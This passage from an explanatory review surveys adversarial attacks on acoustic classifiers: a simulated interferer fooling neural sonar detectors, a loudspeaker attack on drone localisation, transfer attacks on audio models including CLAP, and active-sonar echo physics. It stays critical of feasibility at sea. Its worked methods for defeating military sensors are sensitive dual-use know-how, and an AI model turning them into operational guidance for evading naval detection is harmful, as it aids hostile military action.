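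An attacker might still try to match one particular channel. *Cooperative Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2018) simulates an intruder that tries to pass for a trusted transmitter. The intruder uses BELLHOP to estimate the channel between the real transmitter and a receiver, then shapes its signal to seem as if it came through that channel. According to the paper, this is possible against one receiver if the intruder has a large array of transducers and enough computing power, but orders of magnitude less realistic against several receivers at once. The intruder would also have to keep updating its estimate, because shifting temperature gradients can make a channel model obsolete within minutes.

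## Attacking through a separate sound source

Only one published study appears to have computed an adversarial attack on passive sonar that travels through the water as sound. Robert Bassett, Austin Van Dellen and Anthony Austin, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, describe it in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*. In their simulation, a second sound source near a submarine cut the accuracy of three neural networks from over 95 per cent to almost zero. In the examples they show, the second source was 10 to 20 times weaker than the submarine. But the simulation gives the attacker some advantages that nobody would have at sea.

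### The submarine, the interferer and the detector

In the study's scenario, a submarine tries to pass a single fixed detector without being detected. A nearby interferer emits a signal meant to make the detector's network output "no submarine". Unlike an acoustic decoy, the interferer isn't supposed to attract attention. Ideally, a person looking at the spectrogram would see nothing unusual.

The attacker controls only a(t), the sound that the interferer emits. The submarine emits s(t), and the pressure u in the water follows the wave equation:

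∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + a(t) · δ(x − xₐ) + s(t) · δ(x − xₛ)

Here c is the speed of sound, and ∇²u measures how far the pressure at a point differs from the pressure around it. That difference drives the wave outwards. The two δ terms feed in the sound of the interferer at its position xₐ and of the submarine at xₛ. The detector receives r(t), the pressure at its own position, and converts it into a spectrogram M(r) in decibels. The attacker looks for the a that solves

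maximise L(f(M(r)), y), subject to the wave equation and to a having no content outside a permitted frequency band

As before, f is the network, L is its loss and y is the true class. In the experiments, the attacker chooses only 6,000 sound samples to influence a spectrogram of 12,126 cells.

The formula sets no limit on loudness. To keep the attack quiet, Bassett and colleagues start from silence and improve the signal for at most 100 steps. They use L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients. Every ten steps they check the network's answer, and they stop once it is wrong. The resulting signals are fairly quiet, but not necessarily the quietest that would work.

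The program enforces the frequency limit by removing any part of each change that lies outside the permitted band. The signal starts as silence, so it always stays within the band.

### Simulating the water only once

Most of the computing time goes into the water. The program represents it by a mesh of 11,836 points and divides one second into 6,000 time steps, which makes 71 million pressures. If u now stands for the list of all these pressures, the wave equation becomes

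A u = B a + C s

The matrix A contains the rules of wave motion, while B and C feed in the interferer and the submarine. Another matrix, Dᵀ, picks out the pressures at the detector:

r = Dᵀ A⁻¹ (B a + C s)

The obvious way to evaluate this is from right to left. For every new attack signal, the program simulates all 71 million pressures and keeps only the 6,000 at the detector. To get the gradient, it also has to solve a similar system with the transpose of A. This is the adjoint method, the usual technique for such optimisation problems, and it needs two large simulations per gradient.

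Bassett and colleagues group the multiplication from the left instead. They solve

AᵀY = D

once, before the attack begins, and from then on use r = Yᵀ(B a + C s). Y doesn't depend on the attack signal, so they can reuse it for every step and every attack.

Yᵀ gives the sound that the detector would receive from a click at any point in the water. Suppose a click from the interferer reaches the detector one time step later at 0.5 of its original strength, and again one step after that at 0.2. If the interferer plays 1 and then −1, the detector receives 0.5, then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, then −0.2. The program can calculate the received sound without simulating the water again.

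The gradient can be calculated from the same numbers. Suppose the loss would rise by 2 for each unit added to the detector's 0.5 sample and fall by 1 for each unit added to its −0.3 sample. Raising the interferer's first sample by one unit would then raise the loss by 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

The program needs only one calculation to cover all the detector's samples. The simulated water never changes, so the answer for one moment is also the answer for any other moment, shifted in time. This requires the detector to stay still, though the submarine and the interferer could move.

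The table shows the average time in seconds for each calculation. The objective is the loss for a given attack signal, and the gradient times include the time taken to compute the objective.

| Network | Objective, usual method | Objective, precomputed | Speed-up | Gradient, usual method | Gradient, precomputed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 6.8 | 0.070 | 97 | 13 | 0.15 | 87 |
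| GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 0.049 | 137 | 13 | 0.11 | 118 |
| VGG-19 | 6.7 | 0.10 | 67 | 13 | 0.14 | 93 |

The team computed over 2,300 attack signals in a few hours. At 13 seconds per gradient, even ten gradients for each signal would have taken about three and a half days.

### The experiment and its results

The simulated sea is a square 100 metres on a side, and sound travels through it at 1,525 metres a second. The submarine is 78.5 metres from the detector, and the interferer is 70.7 metres from it. Nothing moves during the one-second simulation.

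Instead of ship noise, the source emits a single pure tone at a multiple of 10 Hz, up to 800 Hz. Tones up to 400 Hz count as "malicious", meaning they come from the submarine, and the rest count as "benign". The interferer may emit frequencies between 100 and 6,000 Hz, but the calculation uses 6,000 time steps a second and so can't represent anything above 3,000 Hz. In practice, only the lower limit matters.

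The three networks are convolutional and were first trained on photographs. Bassett and colleagues retrained the networks' final layers on 3,200 noisy spectrograms, 40 for each tone. They then attacked the networks on 800 other spectrograms, ten for each tone, computing a separate signal for every spectrogram that a network had classified correctly.

| Network | Accuracy without the interferer (per cent) | Accuracy with the interferer (per cent) |
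|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.75 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50 | 0 |
| VGG-19 | 95.88 | 0.125 |

The last figure means that VGG-19 still classified one spectrogram correctly out of 800.

In one example, the submarine emits a 260 Hz tone and Inception V3 classifies it as malicious with 99.0 per cent confidence. An interfering signal with about a tenth of the tone's amplitude (20 decibels lower) reduces that confidence to 0.01 per cent. In another, a signal nearly 20 times weaker than a 70 Hz tone (26 decibels lower) reduces GoogLeNet's confidence from 95.7 to 0.01 per cent. The paper describes many of the other interfering signals as much weaker than the submarine's too, but gives no average or range.

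Sound in this two-dimensional sea spreads as it would in a shallow channel, so being 8 metres closer gives the interferer an advantage of only half a decibel. The attack is therefore weak at the detector as well as at the source.

### What the networks had to decide

The experiment is closer to disguising a submarine than to hiding one, which is what the scenario describes. Every spectrogram contains a tone, and the networks are trained only to classify it as low or high, with no examples of empty water. Half of the spectrograms contain benign tones, and on these the attack makes a harmless source look like a submarine.

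A simple program could do the same job by finding the strongest frequency and checking whether it is above 400 Hz. An interferer ten times weaker than the tone would rarely fool it, because the tone would still be the strongest frequency in the spectrogram. The networks had evidently learned a less reliable rule, even though the classes differ in only one obvious way.

The interferer can't emit sound from 10 to 90 Hz, so it can't cancel a submarine's tone in that range. Yet it made Inception V3 and GoogLeNet misclassify every spectrogram with such a tone that they had previously got right. In the 70 Hz example, the tone stays where it was, and the visible change noted in the paper is at about 1,150 Hz. An interferer can apparently change a model's answer just by adding a little sound to quiet cells of the spectrogram.

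The clean accuracies are less impressive than they look because each test spectrogram has the same tone, positions and water as 40 training spectrograms and differs from them only in its noise. The tests included no new sources and no familiar sources in new places.

The study also lacks a run in which the interferer plays random noise of equal strength. But the spectrograms already contain random noise, and the networks perform well despite it. Many of the attack signals look no different from that noise, so optimising the signals probably causes most of the drop in performance.

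### Noise that the attacker knows in advance

The attacker's biggest advantage in the simulation is knowing the noise. The program computes each attack for one spectrogram whose noise is already fixed. At sea, the interferer would have to emit its signal before the noise existed.

Noise combines with the attack just as the ship's sound does, so an attacker who doesn't know the noise has less control over each cell. Bassett and colleagues suggest future research on a signal that works regardless of the noise.

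The noise is also odd in that its strength in each frequency band is proportional to the strength of the source's own sound in that band. Frequencies far from the tone are therefore almost silent, and the interferer can change them with very little added sound. Real background noise fills those frequencies whether or not a submarine is there. The paper doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so readers can't calculate the signal-to-noise ratio.

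A rough calculation shows how much real noise could matter. If the submarine's tone has a source level of 120 dB and the interferer's signal 100 dB, then with spherical spreading they reach the detector at about 82 and 63 dB. The spectrogram's frequencies are 23 Hz apart, and according to the wind-noise formula given by Morozs and colleagues, a band that wide near 1 kHz contains about 65 dB of noise in a nearly calm wind of 1 metre a second. Even if the interferer put all its power into one cell, its signal would be slightly weaker than that noise. In a 10-metre-a-second wind, the noise would be about 82 dB, roughly as strong as the submarine's tone.

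The attacker could make the interferer louder, but only slightly if the submarine is quiet, because a signal loud enough to stand out from the noise might also be nearly as loud as the submarine.

Timing gives the simulated attacker another advantage. The attack and the detector's one-second recording begin together, so every part of the signal lands in the intended column of the spectrogram. A real attacker wouldn't know when the detector starts each recording. (The paper gives a window of 64 samples, or 11 milliseconds. Its 129 frequencies are what a 256-sample window would normally produce, so 64 may be the step from one window to the next.)

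In other ways the scenario is easier for a real attacker than most. The interferer's operators work with the submarine's crew, who could tell them exactly how fast the submarine's machinery is turning. An attacker disguising somebody else's ship would have to estimate this from a distance.

### How realistic the simulated water is

The simulated sea has no surface or seabed to cause echoes, and it is two-dimensional. A point source in two dimensions acts like an infinitely long vertical line in a real sea, and a click from it trails off instead of ending sharply.

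The edges of the simulated square are meant to absorb all sound, but they do so only when a wave arrives head-on. A wave travelling from the submarine to the detector by way of the left edge meets that edge at about 47 degrees from head-on, and by the standard formula roughly 19 per cent of its amplitude reflects. This artificial echo may be stronger than the attack signal.

The mesh causes more serious errors. Its points are about 0.9 metres apart, and the wavelength at 800 Hz is 1.9 metres, so there are about two points per wavelength, the minimum needed to represent a wave. Engineers using simple elements like these usually want around ten, which this mesh provides only below about 170 Hz. At 1,150 Hz, where the visible change appeared in the 70 Hz example, the wavelength is 1.3 metres, so the mesh can't represent the real wave.

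These errors make the published signals unlikely to work in a real sea. They don't undermine the method, which needs only a record of how a click travels from each source to the detector. An attacker could take that record from a better simulator or a measurement without changing the rest of the calculation. Bassett and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept and their mesh fairly coarse. They expect realistic simulations could take several hours each on specialised computers, which would make precomputation even more useful.

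Measuring the real channel accurately is much harder. An attacker could do it with a hydrophone beside the detector, but a passive detector sends nothing back to show what it received. The attacker would also need white-box access to the network.

### One detector and one bearing

In the experiment, the interferer happens to lie in exactly the same direction from the detector as the submarine, at nine-tenths of the distance. A single hydrophone can't measure direction, but even a hydrophone array in the detector's place would find only one bearing, with no sign of a second source.

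If the interferer were 8 metres to the side of the submarine, the two bearings would differ by about 6 degrees. An array would need to be roughly 60 metres long to separate them at 260 Hz. At a range of 5 kilometres, the difference would be only about a tenth of a degree. An interferer that stays close to its submarine is therefore hard to distinguish from it by bearing alone.

A second detector elsewhere would be a bigger problem for the attacker, who would need a signal that fools both. The interferer's sound arrives 5.1 milliseconds ahead of the submarine's at the original detector, but it would arrive only 3.0 milliseconds ahead at a detector 90 metres directly to the right of the submarine. The difference is more than half a cycle at 260 Hz, so sound that arrived in step with the submarine's tone at one detector would arrive roughly opposed to it at the other.

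The paper's abstract mentions various physical conditions, but all the reported experiments use this one arrangement. They don't show how the attack depends on the interferer's position, or whether it would still work if that position were slightly off.

### A loudspeaker that confuses a drone

Research on flying drones has come closer to an attack that works at many positions and on several sensors. Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025), in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, attacked a drone that finds its position indoors from the sound of its own rotors. Microphones around the drone pick up the rotor noise and its reflections from the walls, and a transformer estimates the drone's position from these sounds.

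The attacker uses one fixed loudspeaker that plays a sum of sine waves:

a(t) = Σₖ αₖ · sin(2πkt)

The program chooses the amplitudes αₖ. The frequencies k lie between 50 and 2,000 Hz and fit a whole number of cycles into the rotors' cycle. This lets the attack repeat indefinitely without anyone computing a new signal every second. The attack is also harder to notice, because a sound with a different rhythm would stand out against the rotors.

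Shor and colleagues had full knowledge of the localisation network and used PGD to find one signal for all the drone's positions and orientations. They penalised signals that exceeded limits on amplitude and power, none of which was more than half the average for the drone's own sound. For the largest of the three indoor spaces, an apartment, each step of the attack used 12,575 examples. A single step took nearly an hour on one graphics processor, or almost two hours when they also optimised the loudspeaker's position.

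Letting the program choose the loudspeaker's position brought little benefit. In the apartment, a loudspeaker fixed at the centre did almost as well. The choice mattered somewhat more in the other two spaces when the limits on the attack were tight.

The table gives the average position error in the apartment as a percentage of the room's scale, under weak and strong background noise. The limits are in the study's own units.

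| Attack | Error with weak noise | Error with strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| Amplitude limit 0.1, power limit 0.25 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| Amplitude limit 0.5, power limit 0.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Amplitude limit 1, power limit 2 | 37.2 | 35.0 |

Without any noise, the error rose from 4.87 per cent to as much as 37.4 per cent. Loosening the limits further had almost no effect, probably because little accuracy remained. If the error is a straight-line distance, a drone that always estimated its position as the centre of a square room would be wrong by about 38 per cent on average.

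Strong random noise raised the error to 14.7 per cent, much less than the strongest attacks did. The comparison doesn't match their strengths exactly, because the study limits the attack at the loudspeaker and not at the microphones, but it suggests that the computed signal does far more than add noise.

The team also tried to make the drone's position estimate match a particular false location. This worked almost perfectly for some locations, but for others the attack left the error almost unchanged. An attacker may therefore be unable to produce some specific wrong answers.

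The drone result supports the idea that one signal can work through many channels, but the program computed and tested the signal on the same positions. The attacker also knows the room's acoustics, which a network supplies as simulated impulse responses. Shor and colleagues describe the underlying acoustic data as real, but the rooms come from Matterport3D and Replica, which are collections of three-dimensional scans, not sound recordings. Shor and colleagues also did not play the attack to a flying drone.

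### Recovering the attack signal

The same study proposes a defence that uses the drone's control over its own noise. The drone slightly delays the rotation of all its rotors, which delays the rotor sound but not the loudspeaker's. Comparing recordings made with different delays then reveals the attack.

Suppose the rotor sound at one microphone begins with the value 3, and the attack's first three values are 1, 4 and −2. At time 0, the microphone records 3 + 1 = 4. The drone then delays its rotors by one time step, so the 3 arrives at time 1. The microphone records 3 + 4 = 7, and subtracting the 4 recorded at time 0 leaves 3. With a delay of two steps, it records 3 − 2 = 1 at time 2, and the same subtraction leaves −3.

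The recovered attack is 0, 3, −3, which is the real attack with 1 subtracted from every value. In general, if p(t) is the attack at the microphone, a delay of j steps gives p(j) − p(0). The method can't determine p(0), so Shor and colleagues set it to zero. They subtract the recovered signal from the recording and give the result to the localisation network. Against the strongest attack, this reduced the error from about 37 per cent to below 6 per cent, close to the original 4.87 per cent.

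The method takes several seconds to recover one waveform, and the attack has to repeat unchanged throughout. If the drone moved during that time, the sound from the loudspeaker would change. The team tested the defence without background noise, which would add errors to every subtraction.

This defence can't be used in the same form for passive sonar, because the listener can't control the submarine's noise. The crew could vary the engine speed, but they are on the attacker's side. The method would suit an underwater vehicle that locates itself from its own sound.

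### The lack of trials in water

Searches of research papers and the web, including a search in Chinese, found no follow-up to the submarine study and no test of such an attack in a tank, in a lake or at sea. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* has not been revised since it appeared in February 2024, and its public record lists no journal publication. Navies may have run trials without publishing them.

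The most similar outdoor experiment concerns an acoustic attack on storage hardware rather than on a classifier. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) considers an attacker who plays tones at the resonant frequencies of a submerged data centre. The vibrations travel through the structure and shake the storage devices inside. The attacker has to keep a sound source nearby, and the defenders try to find it.

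The source of a steady tone is hard to locate from differences in arrival time because each cycle looks like the one before. *On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources* (2026) describes a test on a lake with several fixed receivers and one that moved. A remote-controlled boat carried a loudspeaker at distances of up to 15 metres. In nine of ten trials, the system found the loudspeaker and tracked it with an error below 2 metres. The loudspeaker was a studio model designed for air, so the system might not be as accurate under water. An interferer that played a steady tone near a group of sonar receivers would still risk revealing its position.

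Researchers could test the submarine attack in a tank, without a submarine. The wavelength at 260 Hz is nearly 6 metres, which is awkward for a tank, but they could make all the distances 20 times smaller and all the frequencies 20 times higher. The 100-metre square would shrink to 5 metres, the 260 Hz tone would become 5.2 kHz, and the one-second recording would last 50 milliseconds. They could then measure the tank's impulse responses, including its wall reflections, and compute an attack for them. Playing that attack repeatedly over fresh noise would show how much of the simulated success depends on knowing the noise beforehand.

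## Attacking a classifier that cannot be inspected

Navies keep their classifiers and training recordings secret, so an attacker at sea could not compute the classifier's gradient. The attacker could instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, or send many trial inputs to the real classifier and learn from its outputs. An attacker who also does not know the exact sound that will reach the hydrophone could use a universal perturbation.

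### Computing the attack on a surrogate

A perturbation computed on a surrogate classifier transfers if it also fools the real classifier, called the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a strict form of transfer attack in which the attacker never queries the target.

Suppose the target is the toy classifier with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂. It gives the input (0.60, 0.70) a score of 0.4 and classifies it as "cargo ship". The attacker can't see the weights and trains a surrogate with the score 5x₁ − 4x₂. The surrogate's weights are wrong but have the right signs, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (0.50, 0.80), which the target also misclassifies. A worse surrogate, 3x₁ + x₂ − 2.2, also classifies the original input correctly, but FGSM then lowers both input values, to (0.50, 0.60). This reduces the surrogate's score from 0.3 to −0.1 but the target's only from 0.4 to 0.3, so the target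 still classifies the input as "cargo ship".

With many inputs, even a poor surrogate can be useful. If a linear target has N weights of size w, and the surrogate has the right sign for a share q of them, the target's score moves by

(2q − 1) · N · w · ε

For a spectrogram of 20,000 numbers and q = 0.6, the effect is only a fifth of the white-box effect, but about 28 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. Much of that advantage over noise comes from setting every number separately, which an attacker who emits sound into the water can't do.

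According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), untargeted perturbations that transfer are easy to find, but targeted ones rarely produce the attacker's chosen label on the target classifier. Getting a warship classified as a trawler would therefore be harder than causing just any error. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found noticeable differences in how often perturbations transferred, even between two surrogates that differed only in their random weights. Attackers who can't test their perturbations on the target often use several surrogates at once, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) recommends, so that the result depends less on the peculiarities of any one network.

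Attacks on audio models seem hard to transfer from one model to another. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the usual practice of computing each attack on a single speech recogniser. *Time Shuffle* (Deng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still describes the transfer of existing audio attacks as poor.

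### Transfer tests on underwater sound

The white-box study *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* did not test whether attacks transfer between networks. Its four networks tended to make different mistakes under attack, which suggests that targeted attacks may transfer poorly between them. Kurtin and Yu transferred an attack between whale-call classifiers, but they had trained their surrogate on the target classifier's outputs.

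Two papers from a group at Harbin Engineering University study audio classification in general but include ShipsEar among their test datasets. The fuller one, *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (Tian, Long and colleagues, 2025), reports that attacks transfer badly between networks that read the waveform and networks that read a mel-spectrogram. On UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city noises, a perturbation computed on a waveform ResNet18 fooled that network on 96 per cent of clips but a spectrogram ResNet18 on only 19 per cent. In the other direction, the figures were 89 and 24 per cent.

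The obvious remedy is to attack both kinds of network together and carry the combined gradient back to the waveform. With equal weights, though, the waveform network tended to dominate. Tian and colleagues therefore adjust the waveform network's weight, η, at each step:

η = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ρ − 1)))

To find ρ, the program attacks each network separately for one trial step, then attacks both together, and measures how closely each separate output resembles the combined one. It then divides the spectrogram network's similarity by the waveform network's. With k set to 3, as in the paper, a ρ of 0.8 lowers the waveform network's weight from 0.5 to 0.35.

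The table gives the percentage of UrbanSound8K clips on which the resulting perturbations fooled each network.

| Target network | Waveform version | Spectrogram version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (the surrogates) | 96.6 | 89.8 |
| ResNet50 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| DenseNet121 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| ResNet18 trained on attacked examples | 6.8 | 6.1 |

The published averages, 46.5 and 47.7 per cent, include the surrogates. Without them, the averages fall to 36.5 and 39.3 per cent. The attacks transferred best to ResNet50, a deeper network related to the surrogates.

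For ShipsEar, the paper gives results only as bar charts. The surrogates were a waveform ResNet18 and a spectrogram transformer. The perturbations transferred to both waveform and spectrogram convolutional networks, more often with adaptive weights than with equal ones. In their other 2025 paper, Tian and colleagues trained a separate network to generate the perturbations, using the losses of one waveform surrogate and one spectrogram surrogate. The abstract reports better transfer than earlier methods on both datasets but gives no numbers.

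These results are probably optimistic for an attacker at sea. The surrogates and targets appear to have been trained on the same dataset, and the fuller paper doesn't describe separating the data by ship or recording. It also has no random-noise control. It limits the perturbation to 0.01 per waveform sample, however loud the ship is. A perturbation at that limit is 20 dB weaker than a clip with a typical sample magnitude of 0.1, but as strong as one with a typical magnitude of 0.01.

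No one appears to have published a test in which a perturbation was computed on a surrogate trained on one ship dataset and used against a classifier trained on another. No one appears to have played a transferred attack in water, either.

### Why queries rarely work against sonar

*BlackboxBench* (2023) divides query attacks into two types. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the classifier's probabilities and can estimate the gradient without knowing the weights by changing one input value at a time and observing how the probabilities change. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final answer. One common method starts from an input that the classifier gets wrong and moves it towards the original input until the answer is about to change. The attacker then tests small random changes to estimate the direction of the decision boundary and follows it towards the original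 input.

Combining queries with a surrogate works well. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, used a surrogate's gradients to choose each new query. Against one image classifier they succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, with a median of six queries. *A Black-Box Query Adversarial Attack Method for Signal Detection Networks* uses the decision-based approach, changing only the stronger components of the input and counting an attack as successful when 30 per cent of the detected signals disappear. The attack lowered the detector's mean average precision by 43.6 per cent, but the attacker had to see which detections remained after each attempt.

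An attacker can't see the output of a passive sonar's classifier, which appears on a screen aboard a ship or aircraft. The attacker sees only what the crew does next. A helicopter might turn towards a contact, but its crew may be acting on other sensors or their own judgement. The reaction also comes late and doesn't show how close the classifier was to changing its output.

Time is another obstacle. Estimating one gradient by changing each of the 80,000 samples in a five-second clip, one at a time, would take about 4.6 days of continuous playback. Methods that try random combinations of changes need far fewer queries, but the ship, the noise and the water would still change between attempts. Each attempt would also give the enemy another chance to notice the interferer.

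An attacker who captures, buys or steals a sonar and can run it in a laboratory could query it freely, and might be able to extract the network and mount a white-box attack. Otherwise, an attacker at sea has to prepare the signal without feedback.

### One signal for many ships

An attacker computes a universal perturbation by averaging the loss over many recordings, much as an attacker who doesn't know the channel averages over simulated channels. The attacker can also vary the starting time during the computation, so that the signal doesn't have to start at the same time as the classifier's clip. The attacker can use a surrogate network for the computation.

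This combination has worked on radio signals. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) describes a universal perturbation computed on a simple network and used against a convolutional one. It did roughly as much damage as one computed on the target itself, even when it started at a random time. However, the attackers added it directly to the signal samples, so the test didn't show whether it would still work after transmission.

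In sonar, the perturbation would have to work for different ships, at any starting time and in changing water conditions. A precise arrangement of faint sounds is unlikely to do so. Steady tones or broadband noise with a regular rhythm are more likely to work, but real ships also make these sounds.

### The concept-based attack of November 2026

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) listed transfer and universal perturbations as open questions for sound, and its attacks on a speech recogniser failed when played through the air. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) transferred an attack to audio systems that they never queried while preparing it, and the attack sometimes worked after being played outdoors.

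The attack exploits CLAP (contrastive language–audio pretraining), a type of model with one encoder for sound and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the sound, so a program can classify a sound by finding the description with the most similar list. Developers build many audio systems from a few public CLAP models, which an attacker can download and study.

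Instead of altering an existing recording, the attacker generates a new one:

1. Fine-tune a public sound generator on one class, such as cat meows, so that it produces new examples of that class.
2. Generate a sound by removing noise in steps. At each step, use the gradients of four public CLAP models to push the sound towards a chosen target, such as a gunshot.
3. Make ten candidates and check them with two unrelated audio models. Discard any that neither model assigns to the original class with at least 90 per cent confidence.
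4. Keep the remaining candidate that the CLAP models match most strongly to the target.

In the classification tests, the second step maximises

J(x) = Σₘ wₘ log [ exp(τ · sₘ,ₜ(x)) / Σ꜀ exp(τ · sₘ,꜀(x)) ]

Here sₘ,꜀(x) is CLAP model m's similarity score between the sound x and the description of class c, and t is the target class. The fraction is the model's probability for t, τ controls how sharply that probability responds to similarity, and the four weights wₘ are equal.

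For comparison, Torp and colleagues used PGD to compute small perturbations of real recordings on the same four CLAP models. The table shows the percentage of the time each attack produced the chosen wrong class, with results for ESC-50, a set of 50 everyday sound classes, before the slash and UrbanSound8K after it.

| System | Link to the attacked models | Small perturbation | Concept-based attack |
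|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | One of the four | 89.8 / 83.9 | 86.4 / 78.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Contains one of their encoders unchanged | 26.5 / 28.8 | 45.4 / 35.6 |
| Pengi | Fine-tuned from a CLAP encoder | 14.3 / 19.9 | 31.8 / 27.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Separately trained CLAP encoder | 3.3 / 13.1 | 8.2 / 31.1 |

Small perturbations did slightly better on LAION-CLAP itself, but the concept-based attack transferred better to every system built on CLAP. The attacks differed in strength, however, because the small perturbations were about 28 to 32 dB weaker than the recordings, while the concept-based attack could replace the whole sound.

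The concept-based attack made Audio Flamingo 2 misclassify 69 per cent of the ESC-50 sounds that it would otherwise have got right, compared with 18 per cent for small perturbations. But the model recognised only 18 per cent of the generated sounds without the push towards a target, so the 69 per cent applies only to that minority. The targeted result on UrbanSound8K is stronger evidence. The model assigned the generated sounds to the chosen class 31.1 per cent of the time with the push and 5.6 per cent without it. Those percentages fit a test of 90 sounds, one for each ordered pair of ten classes, in which case the attack succeeded 28 times.

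The concept-based attack still had about 74 per cent targeted success on LAION-CLAP for both datasets after resampling to 8 kHz and back, which removes everything above 4 kHz. The success rate fell further for small perturbations. This test measured success on one of the attacked models, so it doesn't show whether the attack would still transfer to other models after resampling.

For the outdoor test, the team played the sounds through a small studio loudspeaker on a busy Friday evening in Hollywood and recorded them with a professional microphone and an iPhone. They repeated the test in a parked car. On the iPhone recordings, the concept-based attack made Audio Flamingo 2 choose the target class 18 to 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1.25 to 11.8 per cent for small perturbations. The paper doesn't name the dataset for these figures, but it is more likely to be UrbanSound8K than ESC-50,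 on which even the original files succeeded only 8.2 per cent of the time. UrbanSound8K has ten classes, so random guessing would hit the target about 10 per cent of the time. By that measure, the attack had some effect but was unreliable.

### What would carry over to sonar

Sonar developers who reuse public audio models would help an attacker. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship-recognition system that uses an existing speech model as its encoder and adds only a lightweight classifier. If a navy did the same with a public model, an attacker could download the model that much of the navy's system was built from, without seeing any secret recordings.

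Fine-tuning may not remove the weakness. After Torp and colleagues fine-tuned LAION-CLAP for 20 rounds, the concept-based attack's targeted success rate fell only from 86.4 to 82.1 per cent. But they used captioned everyday sounds and a low learning rate, and training on ship noise would probably change the encoder more. They also didn't test any speech models, so their results don't show that Huang and colleagues' classifier is vulnerable.

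A navy's sensors and data would make transfer harder. Its classifier might use LOFAR or DEMON displays, or an array whose frequency response the attacker doesn't know. A surrogate trained on public datasets might therefore rely on different cues than the navy's classifier does. The Hollywood test was also much easier than a test at sea, despite the traffic. The microphone was 46 centimetres in front of the loudspeaker, close enough for the direct sound to dominate, while a hydrophone might be kilometres away.

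The biggest difference is that an interferer can only add to a ship's noise. The concept-based attack needs control of the whole sound, so at sea it would suit a false contact or a vessel quiet enough for the interferer to drown out. In either case, the attacker could instead play a convincing recording of another kind of ship, which needs no surrogate model and might also fool the operator.

The two methods can be hard to tell apart. In two of Torp and colleagues' examples, a system labelled a gunshot as a hammer and a scream as a whistle, which are fairly similar sounds. Their checks required only one of two audio models to recognise the original class, and they ran no systematic listening study. If a generated "cargo ship" fooled a classifier because it had the blade rate and machinery lines of a trawler, it would be an imitation of a trawler.

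## Active sonar echoes and seabed images

Passive sonar relies on the sound a vessel makes. Active sonar sends out a known pulse and can predict roughly what the echo should sound like, which helps it reject other sounds. But the echo also depends on the object's shape and surface, which an attacker may be able to change. The published attacks edit finished seabed images on a computer, without adding sound or changing an object.

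### How an echo forms

If p(t) is the transmitted pulse, the sonar receives

y(t) = h_back ∗ g ∗ h_out ∗ p(t) + v(t) + n(t)

The channels h_out and h_back carry the sound to the object and back, and g is the object's response, which distinguishes its echo from others. The reverberation v(t) consists of echoes of the same pulse from everything else, such as the seabed, the surface and particles in the water. As before, n(t) is ambient noise. Blanford and Williams simulate echoes in much this way in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*. Their program delays and weakens the pulse to account for the trip to the object and back, then convolves it with the known response of a rigid sphere.

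The active sonar equation counts the transmission loss twice:

SNR = SL − 2TL + TS − (NL − AG)

The new term, TS, is the target strength, which is the echo's level one metre from the object minus the level of the sound that hits it. For a rigid sphere with a radius of half a metre, it is about −12 dB. If the sphere is 1 kilometre from a sonar with a source level of 220 dB, spherical spreading lowers the level by 60 dB each way, and the echo returns at 220 − 120 − 12 = 88 dB (ignoring absorption).

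An interferer beside the sphere can match the echo with a source level of 148 dB, or about 5 milliwatts of sound, because its sound travels only one way. At 2 kilometres, 142 dB would be enough, because the echo is 12 dB weaker but the interferer's sound is only 6 dB weaker.

Near the seabed, reverberation often limits a sonar more than ambient noise does. A louder pulse then doesn't help, because it strengthens the echo and the reverberation equally.

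### Why added sound has to match the pulse

Many active sonars use a matched filter, which compares the recording with a copy of the transmitted pulse. At each possible delay, the filter multiplies the two sample by sample and adds up the products. When the copy lines up with an echo, nearly all the products are positive and the sum is large. With unrelated sound, positive and negative products mostly cancel.

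For a pulse of bandwidth B and duration T, the filter boosts a matching sound relative to random noise in the same band by a factor of about B × T, and sound outside the band has almost no effect. Blanford and Williams use a pulse that sweeps from 30 to 10 kHz in half a millisecond, which gives a factor of 10. A 10-millisecond sweep over the same band would give 200, so an attacker playing random noise would need about 200 times as much power as one playing a copy of the pulse.

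Timing matters just as much, because the sonar converts delay into distance. A copied pulse that arrives 10 milliseconds after the real echo looks like a second object 7.5 metres farther away. The copy changes the real echo only if it arrives within about 1/B of it, which is 50 microseconds for this sweep. A computed perturbation would have to consist of many such copies, each with its own delay and strength.

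### From echoes to a picture of the seabed

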